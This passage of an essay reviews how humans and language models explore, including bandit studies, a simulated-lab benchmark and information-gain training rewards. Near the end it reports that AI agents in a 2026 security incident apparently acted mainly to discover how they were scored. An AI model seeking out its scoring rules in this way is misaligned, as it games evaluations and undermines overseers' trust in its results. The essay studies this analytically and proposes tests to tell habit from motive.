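The less valuable the prize people had found, the more time they spent among the random images (a correlation of roughly −0.5), which makes sense because they hoped to find something better. But the people with the 2-franc prize didn't search any less in later rounds, although they could have worked out that the random images led nowhere. Some people who had found the 4-franc prize also kept visiting the random images. No discovery could have earned them more, so the information had no value to them in the decision-theoretic sense. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this,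 since 30 of the 57 could afterwards draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the prize.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared people's choices with those of simulated agents that sought either surprise, information gain or novelty, which they defined as how rarely the agent had seen an image. An agent seeking information gain stops seeking out the buttons once it has learned that they are random, while one seeking novelty keeps going back to them because, with 50 images, each stays fairly rare. The novelty-seeking agent fit most participants best by far, with information gain second. The novelty-seeking agent predicted over 40% of their choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. The model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers don't claim that it describes how people think.

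So people's ratings follow expected learning, while their searches follow novelty. The difference may come from the task. According to *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study with a similar maze, novelty is a natural guide for people who know that a prize exists but not how to reach it. If their task were to draw the most accurate map, going where they were most uncertain might make more sense.

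The simulations by Gruaz and colleagues fit this explanation. With few exceptions, agents that sought information gain were best at discovering every part of an environment and modelling it accurately, while those that sought novelty were best at visiting every part equally often. Agents that sought both came close to the best result on all three tests and also collected rewards well. Seeking novelty could therefore be useful in most environments but wasteful in a maze with an endless supply of random images.

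### Language models that settled too soon

Early language models usually explored too little. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on multi-armed bandits, with a record of past choices in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step and had a summary of the record. In 2025, Schmied and colleagues reported in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that models tended to settle on the best option they had seen so far. The models often described a good strategy but then failed to follow it. Reinforcement learning made them explore more.

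Several studies from 2026 found a similar fault in language models, which is that they explore too little. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripts that explored first and then exploited what they had found beat language models on every task, however many attempts the researchers allowed. When the task was to find the highest value of a hidden function, the models often found a small peak early and spent most of their remaining attempts near it.

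*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) had models choose between two levers. In one version, both levers gave a reward 25% of the time. In the other, one lever gave a reward 75% of the time. The models explored too little in both versions. Sticking to one lever didn't reduce their expected reward when the levers were equal, but the models couldn't have known that. Making their output more random changed their visible behaviour but not their underlying strategy.

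Reasoning seems to help models explore in simple cases. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites a comparison in which models that reason before answering behaved more like people in ordinary bandit problems, but still had trouble directing their exploration in more complicated settings.

Training a model to complete tasks can also make it explore less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore text-based worlds without a task and measured what share of the important places, objects and situations they found. Qwen3-4B, a small model, found 28.5% on average before it was trained on tasks and 18.8% afterward.

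This counts against the idea that a model automatically becomes curious as it gets better at reaching goals. It is weaker evidence about instrumental information-seeking, because a model with no task has no decision that information could improve. However, a model that expected a task to follow would have had a reason to explore first. A more informative test would be to tell the model that a task was coming and see whether it then explored more.

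### Measuring the same thing again

An agent can also look too often in the wrong place. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a simulated laboratory and asked them to find the best of 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters. A model could order 60 measurements, four at a time, and then had to name its choice. Readings had a typical error of 7.3%, so a high reading might mean a good candidate or luck. Most candidates didn't work at all, and the laboratory rejected orders for those.

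For each measurement, the model had to choose between trying something new and repeating an old test. Karim and Keon compared the models with a simple script that tried small changes to its best candidate so far and repeated tests at a fixed rate. They chose that rate after finding out which one worked best, an advantage the models didn't have. One set of candidates was artificial, and the other used real data on a protein called GB1, with the letters scrambled so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The best possible score in both sets was 8.76.

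| | Repeats, artificial | Final choice, artificial | Repeats, protein | Final choice, protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three of the models spent most of their budget repeating tests. On the artificial set, they chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured but had measured too few. On the same set, Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as widely as the script, then usually chose a candidate it had measured only once. It sometimes reasoned for over 16,000 tokens before a single round of orders, so thinking longer about each order didn't solve the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to a sensible balance, although its lead over the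 script on the protein is within the uncertainty of the results.

The three models that repeated so many candidates seem to have done so because they had trouble coming up with new ones. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten untried candidates, repeats on the artificial set fell by 18 to 31 percentage points. On the protein, the list raised the final scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. An organized summary of past readings, like the one that had helped GPT-4, changed the share of repeats by less than five percentage points.

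A version without measurement error reveals more about motives. Measuring the same value again is certain to give the same reading, so a repeat contains no surprise, changes no beliefs, adds nothing that is hard to describe and can't improve the final choice. The three models still used between 52% and 97.5% of their measurements for such repeats, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

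The models might have repeated measurements because they didn't realise that the readings were exact, or because new candidates could be rejected. Karim and Keon therefore ran a separate one-round test in which every candidate was valid, and in one version they told the models that readings were exact. Opus 4.7 still used 24% of its measurements on repeats, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3.1 56%. When the readings were noisy and the prompt gave the size of the noise, these figures rose to 62%, 95% and 94%. The models therefore repeated more measurements when noise made repeats useful, but still made some repeats when they were useless. They may have learned this habit from scientific writing, which often includes advice to repeat measurements.

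Knowledge from training can also remove the need to search. When the protein data kept its real letters, Opus 4.7's first-round picks included the best measured variant in 11 of 20 attempts. Four random picks from the working variants would include it 0.035% of the time.

Exploring better doesn't require a large model. Karim and Keon trained a small network by trial and error on artificial sets of candidates. It chose better on new sets than all five language models did, and it almost never repeated a test.

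### Rewarding models for what they find out

Some developers now reward information gain directly. In *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016) trained small neural networks to uncover a hidden picture one patch at a time. For example, a network might have to decide whether the person in a photograph was wearing a hat. It received a reward for answering correctly, and another after each patch for any improvement in its predictions of the whole picture. The network could therefore earn a reward for uncovering a patch of background that didn't help it answer the question.

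Recent methods for language models count only information about the question. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with training models to search the web over many steps. In such training, the model usually attempts a question several times, and the scores of its final answers are compared. If every attempt fails, the scores don't show which searches were useful.

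Their method rewards each step. As *A²TGPO* (2026) explains, the reward is the change in the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

reward for a step = P(correct answer, after the step) − P(correct answer, before the step)

The last step instead gets the usual score for the final answer. Suppose the question is where the treasure is, the correct answer is site A, and the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each site. A search result that raises its probability for A to 0.8 scores 0.3, and a misleading one that lowers it to 0.2 scores −0.3.

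*CIGPO* (2026) uses the change in the logarithm of the probability. With base-2 logarithms, this equals Enßlin's achieved information gain when the ideal is to know the truth, so the same two results get rewards of 0.678 and −1.322 bits. *CIGPO* takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model so that the reward for a given piece of evidence doesn't change as the model learns.

Unlike a reward for any change in belief, both formulas give a total reward of zero when a second result cancels out the first. They also give no reward, on average, for random noise. But the trainer has to know the correct answer, so these rewards are practical only for training on questions that someone has already answered.

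*InfoPO* (2026) deals with vague requests, where a model has to ask the user what they want. The method compares how probable the model's next action is with the user's reply visible and with it hidden. The bigger the difference, the larger the reward for asking. This reward comes close to the value of information, since a question earns nothing if the reply leaves the next action unchanged. But a question could also earn a reward if a misleading reply changes the action for the worse, and might earn very little if the reply matters only several steps later. The method therefore also rewards the final outcome. *InfoPO* reports that the high information rewards went mostly to steps relevant to the task.

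*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to divide a fixed training budget among partly finished searches. Training branches out from these searches, and more of the budget goes to those that have already made the correct answer more likely.

Wang and colleagues report that their method gave more accurate answers than strong alternatives, including on kinds of questions outside its training, and learned from less data. This shows that the reward can make a model better at searching, but not that the model seeks information for its own sake. Every test gave the model a question to answer, so a model that searched only to find answers would have benefited in the same way. The training could also have simply taught the model to search whenever it sees a question.

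### Motive or habit

Real incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents involved in a security incident that July seemed to be acting mainly to learn how they were scored. The theory of instrumental goals would predict this for agents that wanted to score well, because knowing the scoring rules would help them. The incident also shows that an AI's search for information can cause real harm.

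But the incident can't establish that the agents worked out the value of that information for themselves. Developers train models on huge numbers of scored tasks, so the agents may have acquired a general habit of looking for the scoring rules. The incident is also weak evidence of convergence, because these agents had similar training and faced the same kind of test.

Habit and an instrumental motive can both lead an agent to seek useful information, so the best way to tell them apart is to offer information that has no use. For example, a test could give an agent the detector in the original treasure hunt, where it is useful, and in two variants, where it isn't. In the first variant, the rules force the agent to dig at site A whatever the detector reads. In the second, the agent already has an exact reading and can only take the same one again.

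| Situation | Information about the site | Value to the agent | Agents that would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can choose where to dig | 0.278 bits | 30 units | Instrumental, curious and habitual |
| It must dig at A | 0.278 bits | 0 | Curious and habitual |
| It already has an exact reading | 0 bits | 0 | Habitual only |

The people who kept exploring after finding the 4-franc prize were in a situation like the one in the second row, so at least part of their search wasn't for money. The models that repeated exact readings were in the situation in the third row, where neither usefulness nor a wish to learn explains the behavior well.

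Stopping isn't enough to show an instrumental motive, because training can also teach a model to stop early. Gemini 3.1 Pro named a candidate with a single reading in 78% of its attempts on the artificial set, although another reading could have changed its choice. An instrumental searcher should also keep looking when that is worthwhile, and give up more for information when the stakes are higher. If the treasure were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, the searcher should be willing to give up almost 300 units for the first reading instead of almost 30, even though the reading would contain the same number of bits.

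The test should also differ from anything in the model's training. A model trained with *InfoPO*'s reward might stop asking users questions at the right moment because training had reinforced that habit. Habit would be a less likely explanation if the model showed the same judgement with an unfamiliar instrument, in a task where it had never been rewarded for gathering information.

Testing convergence also requires changing the goal. An agent that wants the treasure to stay buried should give up as much for the detector as one that wants to dig it up. If a model gave something up for readings only when its task was to find something, it would probably have learned to associate looking with finding. Even if it gave up the same amount under both goals, some doubt would remain, because a goal in a prompt may not be the model's final goal. The result would show that the model seeks information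 for whatever task it has accepted, but not what it would try to find out without one.
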